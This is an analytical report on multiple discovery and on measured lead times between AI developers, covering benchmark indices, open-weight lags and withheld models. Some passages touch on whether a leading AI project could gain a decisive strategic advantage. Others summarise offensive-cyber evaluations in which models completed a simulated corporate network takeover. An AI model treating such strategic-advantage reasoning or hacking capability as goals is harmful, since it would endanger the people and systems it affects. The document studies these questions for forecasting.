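The satellite race is a cleaner example. Both governments announced in 1955 that they planned to launch a satellite, and both had learned from German wartime rockets, so neither needed the other's secrets. The United States lagged partly by choice. It had given the job to a Navy project and passed over the Army's rocket team, which got permission to launch only after the Soviet success and then put a satellite in orbit in less than three months. The Army team already knew how to build a rocket, and news of the Soviet launch removed the political obstacle to using one.

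Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that something similar could happen in AI, and calls it a "four minute mile" effect. In May 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy did it less than seven weeks later. Likewise, when one AI laboratory makes a breakthrough, others may realise that they can do it too and put more effort into reproducing it. Epoch AI presents this as a possibility, not a measured effect. Landy had been trying for years and might have succeeded that summer anyway, a common problem with such examples.

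### How unusual is a three-year lead?

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use that time to take over the world, though it is less clear whether it could have. One participant in the reading group argued that the United States could have achieved world domination by attacking Soviet cities while building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its industry in 1941–42, and would probably have survived losing a few cities too.

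AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* discusses how often anybody gets that far ahead. It notes that during the Industrial Revolution there were always at least a few leading nations, which kept each other in check. The essay's author later asked online for examples of companies or research projects about three or more years ahead of their nearest competitors. He excluded niche technologies that nobody else wanted to pursue, and said that solid statistics would be best.

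In the replies, one person asked whether a company has a ten-year lead if its patent takes ten years to expire. The author thought this would be a poor guide to AI, since patent law probably wouldn't stop several projects from competing for such a large prize. Another person pointed out that a company can seem to have a technological lead when its competitors are merely ineffective, and that nobody can be sure a project is years ahead without seeing all the others, since a secret project might already have caught up.

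Asking for examples of long leads can't show how common they are, because people don't send in the short ones. Merton's list of multiples had the same limitation. Bostrom's list of races between states may have the opposite bias. It mostly contains technologies that at least two states badly wanted and eventually got, so it tends to leave out projects whose rivals gave up or never started. For example, no second state has landed people on the Moon in the 57 years since the first crewed landing, so such a list would either omit that landing or record a lead of at least 57 years.

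Even an honest survey of today's leaders would find too many long leads, because a long lead is more likely than a short one to be under way on the day of the survey. Suppose a field has ten leads in succession, nine lasting six months and one lasting five years. Only 10% of the leads are long, but the long one takes up 5 of the 9.5 years, so a survey on a random day has a 53% chance of finding it. To estimate how common long leads are, a researcher would have to choose the technologies before knowing how the races ended, and include those in which no second organisation ever arrived. Without such a sample, the examples show only that leads of three years or more occur, even when the prize is large and the rival is determined.

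### Which problems get solved twice

In ordinary research, the evidence suggests that simultaneous discovery depends more on the exchange of ideas than on a field's general readiness. Scientists who lost contact in the First World War moved towards different topics within a few years, and Soviet and American mathematicians each neglected subjects that the other had developed for decades. The First World War is the stronger case because the separation has a clear starting date and the neutral countries provide a comparison.

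When several capable groups wanted the same thing, general readiness was often enough for a second group to succeed within a few months to about six years. This conclusion rests on a handful of famous cases, and the best known, the Soviet bomb, owed a lot to espionage. Advanced AI is as visible a goal as satellites were in 1955, but a method needed to build it could be as obscure as public-key cryptography was in 1970.

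## Near-simultaneous results in AI research

AI researchers usually post their papers online as soon as they finish them, so the record gives exact dates for near-simultaneous results and shows what each group could have read beforehand. Famous cases can't show how often duplication happens, for the same reason that Merton's list couldn't, but they can help explain why it happens.

### The variational autoencoder

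On 20 December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted a paper on a new way to train neural networks that generate images. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at the London company DeepMind, posted the same central idea 27 days later, on 16 January 2014. Researchers now call this kind of model a variational autoencoder.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. In the variational version, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number, and the computer draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread. After training, the decoder can turn fresh random numbers into new images.

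The difficulty is that a network learns by calculating how a small change in each of its settings would change the result, and a random draw gets in the way of that calculation. The solution in both papers amounts to writing the random number as

$$z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard bell curve that the network's settings don't affect. Suppose $\mu$ is 2, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the computer draws 1.2 for $\varepsilon$. Then $z$ is 2.6. Raising $\mu$ by 0.1 would make it 2.7, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.1 would make it 2.72, so the computer can tell how to adjust both. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), a later account by Kingma and Welling, cites an experiment in which an older method needed about a hundred times as many random draws to be equally precise.

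Most parts of the idea already existed. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) cites a 1995 method that also trained an encoder and a decoder, but with two objectives that were not fully compatible. It also cites a 2013 paper by Tim Salimans and David Knowles that rewrote random draws in a similar way for a different purpose. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) uses mathematical results from 1958 and 1964. Parts of the idea had therefore been available for half a century, but they had little use until people were training large networks on large collections of images.

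There is good evidence that this was a true multiple. Rezende and colleagues wrote that the two approaches "were developed simultaneously", and Kingma and Welling added a note to a later version of their paper saying that the DeepMind work was independent. The note is stronger evidence because Kingma and Welling had posted first and had nothing to gain by sharing the credit. The two papers also derive the trick in different mathematical ways, which would be less likely if one group had copied the other.

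The groups had some knowledge of each other's work, however. Wierstra had co-written an October 2013 paper on a related kind of autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling cite. By June 2014, Kingma, Rezende, Mohamed and Welling had written a paper together.

### Image captions in November 2014

Between October and December 2014, several groups posted papers on neural networks that could describe a photograph in a sentence. Junhua Mao and colleagues, at Baidu and the University of California, Los Angeles, posted theirs in early October, and Ryan Kiros and colleagues in Toronto posted theirs in November. Four more papers followed within ten days: *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues, 2014); *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014); *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (2014), from a team at Microsoft;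 and *Learning a Recurrent Visual Representation for Image Caption Generation* (Chen and Zitnick, 2014). *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Fei-Fei, 2014) appeared in December.

| Posted in 2014 | Paper | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Mao and colleagues | Baidu and UCLA |
| 10 November | Kiros and colleagues | Toronto |
| 17 November | Donahue and colleagues | Berkeley and others |
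| 17 November | Vinyals and colleagues | Google |
| 18 November | *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* | Microsoft |
| 20 November | Chen and Zitnick | Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft |
| 7 December | Karpathy and Fei-Fei | Stanford |

Most of these systems joined two existing kinds of network. A convolutional network, the standard tool for recognising objects, turned the picture into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which reads or writes a sequence one step at a time, then produced the caption word by word. Google's version learned to maximise

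$$\log p(S\mid I)=\sum_t \log p(S_t\mid I,S_0,\ldots,S_{t-1}),$$

where $I$ is the image and $S_t$ is the word at position $t$. For a photograph with the caption "a dog on a beach", training raises the probability of "dog" given the picture and the word "a", then of "on" given the picture and "a dog", and so on.

The main shared cause was a translation method published in the summer and autumn of 2014, in which one recurrent network encodes a sentence as a list of numbers and another decodes the list into a different language. Vinyals and colleagues describe their captioning system as the same method with a picture in place of the original sentence. The other ingredients were good object recognition, which dated from 2012, and COCO, a new public collection of captioned photographs. Oriol Vinyals had co-written one of the translation papers, posted on 10 September, so Google took at most about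 ten weeks to publish its captioning system once the last ingredient was available.

The dates still make the discoveries look more closely bunched than they were. Submissions to CVPR 2015, a leading computer vision conference, were due in mid-November, and five of the seven papers appeared there. A deadline can pull together work that would otherwise have come out over several months. On the other hand, the December date on Stanford's paper makes Stanford look three weeks behind Google, but Business Standard's *A software that reads images as humans do* shows that both groups described their systems on the same Monday. Stanford Engineering says the Stanford paper took two years of work.

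The seven papers also may not be seven independent discoveries. Lawrence Zitnick co-wrote both of the papers that had Microsoft connections. Vinyals, Jeff Donahue and Trevor Darrell had co-written a 2013 paper on using object-recognition networks for other tasks, and all three co-wrote captioning papers posted on 17 November. Mao's paper had been public for more than six weeks by then. Vinyals and colleagues call it "very similar to the present proposal" in a later revision of their own paper, but we can't tell from the revision when they first read it.

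The results were probably partly independent discoveries by people who read the same papers and in some cases had worked together. Stanford's long project and Google's translation work make simple copying unlikely. Karpathy and Fei-Fei mention that several closely related preprints appeared while they were submitting their own, too late to explain their basic design.

As with the telephone, who was first depends on the threshold. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) credits the first neural approach to Kiros and colleagues, whose earlier model used only a fixed number of preceding words. Mao's network was recurrent, and Google's scored much better. On one set of photographs, Google's network raised the best score for matching the words of human captions from 25 to 59, while people scored about 69. Google's advantage didn't last long. A later paper by Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), also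 called *Show and Tell*, reports that Google's entry tied with one from Microsoft Research in a 2015 captioning contest.

### Reasoning models

The next case is harder to classify because the followers knew that the leader had succeeded. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released the full version, R1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5 the same day.

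All three companies used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes successful behaviour more likely. DeepSeek's method scores each attempt against the others. If the model makes several attempts at a problem and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If one of four attempts is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then strengthens the reasoning that led to the right answer and weakens the rest. In DeepSeek's main experiment, this method raised a model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any human examples of good reasoning.

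DeepSeek had published that formula in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it didn't get this part from OpenAI. But OpenAI revealed in its announcement that o1 had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning, and that it did better with more training and more time to think. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, but published several complete examples.

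Many outsiders guessed that o1 also needed a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or a search through branching possibilities like a chess program's. DeepSeek tried both and reported that they failed, and Moonshot found that it could do without them. Rivals had therefore learned roughly the right direction from the announcement but had to find out for themselves which details mattered. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said after R1's release that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

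By this report's definitions, R1 and Kimi k1.5 were partly imitations of o1, because their developers had learned the general method from OpenAI and could study the product. As a pair, they look much more like a multiple. Their release on the same day probably means little, since Chinese New Year was nine days later and both companies may have wanted to finish before the holiday.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

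On 15 and 16 July 2025, contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, attempted six new problems. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of them, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model two days later. Both models wrote ordinary mathematical prose and kept to the contestants' time limit of 4.5 hours a day.

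Neither company could have copied the other's answers, because nobody outside the organising committee had seen the problems beforehand. The shared cause is clearly that both had spent the previous year on reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Gold was also the obvious next target, because DeepMind had won the equivalent of a silver medal in 2024 with a quite different system that wrote proofs in a formal computer language.

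The two-day gap is almost useless as a measure of the lead. No company could pass the test before the contest was held, and DeepMind then waited for the official graders, whereas OpenAI had hired former medallists to mark its proofs. Ties also occur easily on a test with six problems. Both companies could have scored 35 even if one had reached this standard in March and the other in July.

Another company, Harmonic, announced a gold-level score on 28 July with a system that used formal proofs. The method was different, but the result is still evidence of when machines could solve Olympiad problems. DeepSeek followed in November with an open-weight model that it said had reached the same standard on the 2025 problems, which were public by then.

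### When nobody else was close

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had no close rival when it appeared. In November 2020 it won CASP, a contest whose organisers keep the true structures secret until teams have submitted their predictions. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, far ahead of the runner-up, a group led by David Baker at the University of Washington. DeepMind had also won the previous contest, in 2018.

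DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2's method at the CASP meeting but did not publish the full paper and code until July 2021. Baker's group used the outline to build RoseTTAFold, which it posted in June 2021. RoseTTAFold was a large improvement on the group's earlier work but still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. OpenFold, an academic reconstruction whose builders had access to DeepMind's code, matched AlphaFold 2 in 2022. The lag was therefore about seven months for a weaker system and well over a year for an equal one, and both systems were at least partly imitations. Nobody knows how long an equal system would have taken if DeepMind had not disclosed its method or code.

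Crystallographers sometimes solve the same protein structure within months of each other, but AlphaFold 2 needed experts in machine learning and biology to work together for years on a project most laboratories couldn't afford.

The lag was shorter for AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. DeepMind described it in May 2024 and held back the code until November. By September the start-up Chai Discovery had released a model that it said was about as accurate, and a group at MIT released another in November. Both groups could work from DeepMind's detailed paper, and by 2024 far more people had the necessary skills.

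A published idea can also go largely unused for years. In March 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the basic method of diffusion models, which is to add noise to an image in small steps, train a network to reverse the steps, and then start from pure noise to make a new image. The pictures weren't very good, and most researchers worked on other methods. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method by another route in 2019, and in June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel showed that a modified version of the 2015 method could compete with the best image generators. OpenAI, Google and the start-up Stability AI all presented powerful diffusion-based image generators between April and August 2022.

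For five years, then, publication alone did little. The rush came after somebody showed that the method worked well.

### How developers come to hold the same ideas

The captioning groups got their shared ideas mainly from papers, but leading developers now publish less about their best systems. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the questions also became harder.

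Secrecy makes publication dates a poor guide to who was ahead. DeepMind trained a large language model called Gopher in late 2020, about half a year after OpenAI had described GPT-3, but did not announce Gopher until December 2021. An outsider would have estimated DeepMind's lag from the publication dates at a year and a half.

An idea also stays secret only as long as everyone who has it keeps quiet. OpenAI never published o1's training method, but within about four months DeepSeek and Moonshot had both published methods that gave similar results.

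Researchers who change employers also carry ideas with them, including knowledge of which experiments failed, which seldom gets into papers. In 2025 Meta hired a number of OpenAI researchers, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1, and Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new AI laboratory. California law makes it hard for companies to stop employees from joining a competitor. Staff moves probably matter most for methods that are simple to explain once somebody has found them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much time these moves save, because a company that hires a rival's researchers usually also buys more computers and changes its plans.

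When a developer releases a model's weights, others can skip the original training, which is the most expensive part of the work. After DeepSeek released R1's weights, for example, other developers could run the model, examine it and train it further. Open weights therefore spread a capability even to people who don't understand how the first developer achieved it.

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can spread a capability even when the parameters are secret. DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same medium-sized Alibaba model. The model scored 47.0% on the school mathematics contest after direct reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on examples written by R1. At that size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than repeating the process that had produced that model. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected only 1,000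 worked solutions from a Google reasoning model and trained another Alibaba model on them in 26 minutes. The resulting model beat o1's preview version on some competition mathematics.

These experiments make catching up look easier than it is. The Alibaba models already contained a lot of mathematical knowledge, and the examples mainly trained them to use it. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy, so it can more easily help a follower get close to the leader than overtake it. DeepSeek concluded that going further would probably still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

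Developers disagree about how much distillation has contributed to particular models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek said it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI models. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. If the figures are right, the three companies made a serious effort to copy Claude, but the figures don't measure how much this improved their models.

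Shared hardware and benchmarks lead developers towards the same ideas even when no one leaks a secret. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that methods often win because they suit the available chips. Companies that all buy graphics processors will tend to prefer methods that run well on them, and larger models will become affordable to them at about the same time. Developers who use the same benchmark, such as COCO, share a definition of success and can see from a rival's score what is possible.

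How much time a follower saves by knowing that something works depends on what the news reveals. Imagine a team with three promising approaches, each of which takes four months to test, and only one of which will succeed. If the team tests them one after another in random order, it will need eight months on average. If a rival's announcement reveals the right one, the team will need four. An announcement that revealed only that one of the three works would not shorten the search, but it might persuade the company's managers to pay for all three tests at once. The o1 case fits the first kind of announcement, and the second resembles what the Soviet satellite did for the US Army's rocket team.

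### Shared language models and the range of ideas

Researchers may also duplicate each other's work because they now ask the same few language models for ideas. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics and found that only about 200 per topic were distinct. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models also give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly produced some version of a river or a weaver. Two laboratories that use different models may therefore get less varied ideas than they expect.

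Both studies measured how similar texts were, but a researcher can throw away the obvious suggestions, and two groups that start from the same sentence may do quite different experiments. Si's 4,000 ideas also came from one model under much the same instructions, so the count is weak evidence of what thousands of researchers with different questions would get.

Studies of published papers are more relevant here, but their results differ. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers and found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research did. However, they counted any use of AI, including older methods for analysing data, and their records go back to 1980, so the narrowing can't be attributed to language models. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, studied language models specifically. Using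 more than two million preprints, they found that scientists who seemed to have started writing with these models later cited a more varied set of earlier work. This is some evidence against narrowing, though citing more varied work doesn't necessarily lead to more varied findings.

None of these studies counted how often two groups made the same discovery. In a follow-up study, Si and colleagues (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a project based on an idea from either a person or a language model. After seeing the results, reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from marked down the model's ideas much more than the human ones. Ideas that look good on paper can turn out badly, so even if two laboratories receive the same suggestion from a language model, it may not lead either of them to a discovery.

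## Measured gaps between AI developers

To measure a lag, an observer chooses a capability threshold and records when each developer first passes it. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long before each open-weight model's release the first closed model at least as good came out.

It is difficult to decide when one model is at least as good as another. A single test is useful only for a limited time, because Epoch AI finds that leading models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. After that, a follower can appear to have caught up because the test has become too easy to separate the two.

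Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Harder benchmarks are more informative about the strongest models. Equal differences on the scale are meant to represent equally impressive gains. Epoch sets the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

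For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that converts an index value $C$ into an expected score. Such a curve has the form

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-d)}},$$

where $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how steeply scores rise. Suppose that $d$ is 140 and $a$ is 0.25. A model at 130 on the index would get about 8% of the questions right, one at 140 would get 50%, one at 150 would get 92%, and one at 160 would get 99%. The step from 130 to 140 adds 42 percentage points, but the step from 150 to 160 adds only 7, although both are ten points on the index.

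### A year at the top, then seven weeks

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and had the highest index score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, a count that includes changes between models from the same company. Epoch AI's full table of scores, compiled in September 2026, also has 17 record-holders after GPT-4, but only nine of them took the lead from a different company. The other eight were OpenAI models that replaced earlier OpenAI models. Between GPT-4's release and 9 June 2026, OpenAI had the top-scoring model 86% of the time, including three unbroken runs of about six or seven months since September 2024.

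So seven weeks underestimates the lag. A better measure is the time until a different developer released a model that matched or beat the record-holder's score. For the 16 record-holders from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median time in Epoch's table is about three months. The shortest was 16 days, when OpenAI's o3 passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. The longest was 216 days, from o3 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

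Very small differences in score can greatly change these figures. xAI's Grok 4 came out 84 days after o3 and scored 146.91, against o3's 147.06. Each score is uncertain by more than a point in either direction, so Grok 4 may well have equalled o3. If it did, the longest lag on the list would shrink by more than half.

Epoch also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so old scores can change. When it published its count of leading models in July 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains a later change to the statistical method, which may shift the older scores again. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, the record at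 the time.

### When the second and third developers arrived

The table below uses all the models in Epoch's September data, which run to 13 August 2026. A list of record-holders would leave out developers that reached a score without setting a record, so it couldn't show when the third developer reached that score. A developer reaches a score on the day it releases its first model with that score or higher.

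| Index value | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | OpenAI, 14 March 2023 | Anthropic, 29 February 2024 (352 days later) | Google, 14 May 2024 (427 days) |
| 140 | OpenAI, 17 December 2024 | Anthropic, 24 February 2025 (69 days) | Google, 31 March 2025 (104 days) |
| 150 | OpenAI, 7 August 2025 | Google, 18 November 2025 (103 days) | Anthropic, 5 February 2026 (182 days) |
| 160 | OpenAI, 23 April 2026 | Anthropic, 9 June 2026 (47 days) | nobody by 13 August 2026 (more than 112 days) |

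At the three higher thresholds, the second developer took between seven weeks and three and a half months. The third took three and a half months in one case, six in another, and an unknown time in the last. The known lags are much shorter than those at 125, but three thresholds are too few to show a trend.

These lags depend heavily on the choice of threshold. GPT-5 scores exactly 150 because Epoch defined the scale that way. If the threshold were 150.1, OpenAI would have passed it two months later, with GPT-5 Pro, and Google's lag would fall from 103 days to 42. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, so lowering the threshold to 149.9 would cut Anthropic's lag from 182 days to 109. If the threshold were 139.5 instead of 140, the second developer to reach it would be DeepSeek, whose R1 model arrived 34 days after o1.

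Even GPT-4's year-long lead is shorter if the threshold is lowered to 120, which Anthropic passed with Claude Instant in August 2023, only 148 days after GPT-4. That result is rather doubtful, because the table puts Claude Instant, a cheap, fast model, above Claude 2, Anthropic's flagship at the time. But GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the true lag could be much shorter than a year.

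A forecaster should therefore look at many thresholds, as the three-month median does, and avoid relying on any round number.

A developer's lag at one threshold is also a poor predictor of its lag at the next. DeepSeek was about a month behind OpenAI at 139.5 and almost a year behind at 150. Meta passed 140 about 16 months after OpenAI but passed 150 only eight months after it, because a single release in April 2026, Muse Spark, passed both values. Developers that seldom release models will look further behind than they are for much of the time, then seem to catch up suddenly when they release one.

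### Open-weight models

The lag of open-weight models is worth measuring separately because anyone can run a model once its parameters are public. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023. It found an average lag of four months for January to late May 2026.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was no better than it. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the average lag is longer than the lag on the day of release.

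Epoch's test for "no better" is lenient, because an open model that is probably a little worse can still count as having caught up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated the open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

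Six months also fits better with Epoch's average difference in score during the same period, which was 8 points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete half the time, according to METR's measurements. If that still held, a model with an 8-point lead could complete tasks about three times as long at the same success rate.

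The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured the same lag for hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April, did about as well as a closed model from the previous November.

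AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps in sequence. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network tests as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer networks. It also thinks its methods slightly underestimated the open models.

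GLM-5.2 is an example of how much a lag depends on the measure. Each figure in the table is the time between GLM-5.2's release and the release of either a closed model it had matched or the first closed model to score at least as high.

| Measure | Closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
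| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch's index | Gemini 3 Pro | about 7 months |

These figures don't measure the gap to the best closed model available in June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI likewise warns that matching February's models is little indication of whether open developers will soon match the big jump that closed models made in April.

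Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a similar case. It reached a level on Epoch's index that OpenAI had first passed less than five months earlier. But The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on hacking in joint British and American tests, though it beat GLM-5.2.

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's general figure rose slightly between its two studies while AISI's fell, but the figures cover different skills and periods, and AISI's public comparison is based on two models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of following furniture-assembly instructions from photographs.

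### Two models on one network

Most of the problems with an index disappear if the threshold is a single task that a model either completes or doesn't. One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's computer system with about 20 machines. An attacker has to get through 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps in AISI's tests, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and that model succeeded in two of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

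The lag between the two announcements was 16 days. Three successes against two is far too small a difference to show that either model was better. Ten attempts can also miss a real ability. A model with a one-in-ten chance of completing the network would fail all ten attempts with probability

$$0.9^{10}\approx 35\%,$$

so an earlier model might have been capable of it without anybody noticing. AISI's networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so completing one doesn't mean that a model could take over a well-defended company.

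Whether Anthropic or OpenAI came first depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they had been using it to find and fix software flaws before the public could. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. Anthropic was about two weeks ahead if a restricted preview counts, but OpenAI was first if the model must be available to the public.

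### What release dates leave out

As with DeepMind's Gopher, a developer may have a model long before outsiders hear of it. Suppose the leader finishes a model at time $a_1$ and releases it after a delay of $d_1$, while the follower finishes at $a_2$ and waits for $d_2$. The lag that outsiders measure is

$$(a_2+d_2)-(a_1+d_1)=(a_2-a_1)+(d_2-d_1).$$

If both companies wait equally long to release their models, the delays cancel out and the measured lag is correct, although both dates are wrong. But if the leader is six months ahead and tests its model for five months before release, while the follower waits only one month, outsiders will measure a lag of only two months.

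For example, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Going by release dates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from OpenAI for 16 days in between. If o3 was already as good in December as it was in April, Google was never ahead in that period, and it took 333 days to match o3 rather than 216. The 333-day figure may be wrong too, because OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, and Google presumably had Gemini 3 Pro for a while before its release.

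The dates don't show how a follower caught up, either. A developer that distilled a rival's model is counted the same way as one that worked everything out for itself. The models that passed 140 were all reasoning models, and they came out after OpenAI had announced the general method behind o1, so the short lags in that row are probably due in part to imitation. Those lags are good evidence of how soon followers arrive when they can study the leader's product, but weaker evidence of how soon a second developer would arrive if the leader neither announced nor sold anything.

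Developers may also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch thinks there is some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on tests that aren't public. If so, the index understates the open-weight lag.

Finally, an average lag includes only the followers that reached the threshold. Fourteen developers in Epoch's table had passed 125 by mid-August 2026, but only ten had passed 150. Mistral passed 120 in February 2024, three days before the release of Claude 3 Opus. It did not pass 140 until April 2026, about 16 months after OpenAI, and had not passed 150 by August. Microsoft has no scored model in the table after December 2024. An average of the lags at 150 would leave out both companies, making it look easier to follow the leader than it was.

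The open-weight lag has a related problem. It tracks whichever open-weight model is best at the time, and several companies have held that position in turn. Open-weight developers first passed 150 in April 2026, about eight months after OpenAI, but DeepSeek, which had been the best known of them, took almost four months longer. The lag is useful for estimating when anyone will be able to download a given capability, but it is too optimistic as a forecast for a particular developer.

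### Models that developers hold back

The difference between public and internal capability matters more when companies keep their best models to themselves, as they did in several ways in 2026. Some models never get a score on Epoch's index, which requires results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch's July data list Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google system for mathematicians without an index value. A company could therefore take the lead on the index's own benchmarks without the index changing.

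Other models are available only to approved customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to vetted security customers after the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released one underlying model on 9 November under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, is mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme. In a case like this, the public model may be a poor guide to what the developer's model can do in hacking and biology, even if it is a fair guide to the developer's general capability.

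Developers of open-weight models can delay releasing a whole model, but they can't hold back part of it in this way, because users who have the parameters can often remove the safeguards. If closed developers hold back more and open ones don't, the measured lag between them will shrink even when the true lag stays the same. For example, if a closed developer lengthens its testing from one month to four and an open one changes nothing, the open model will appear to have gained three months.

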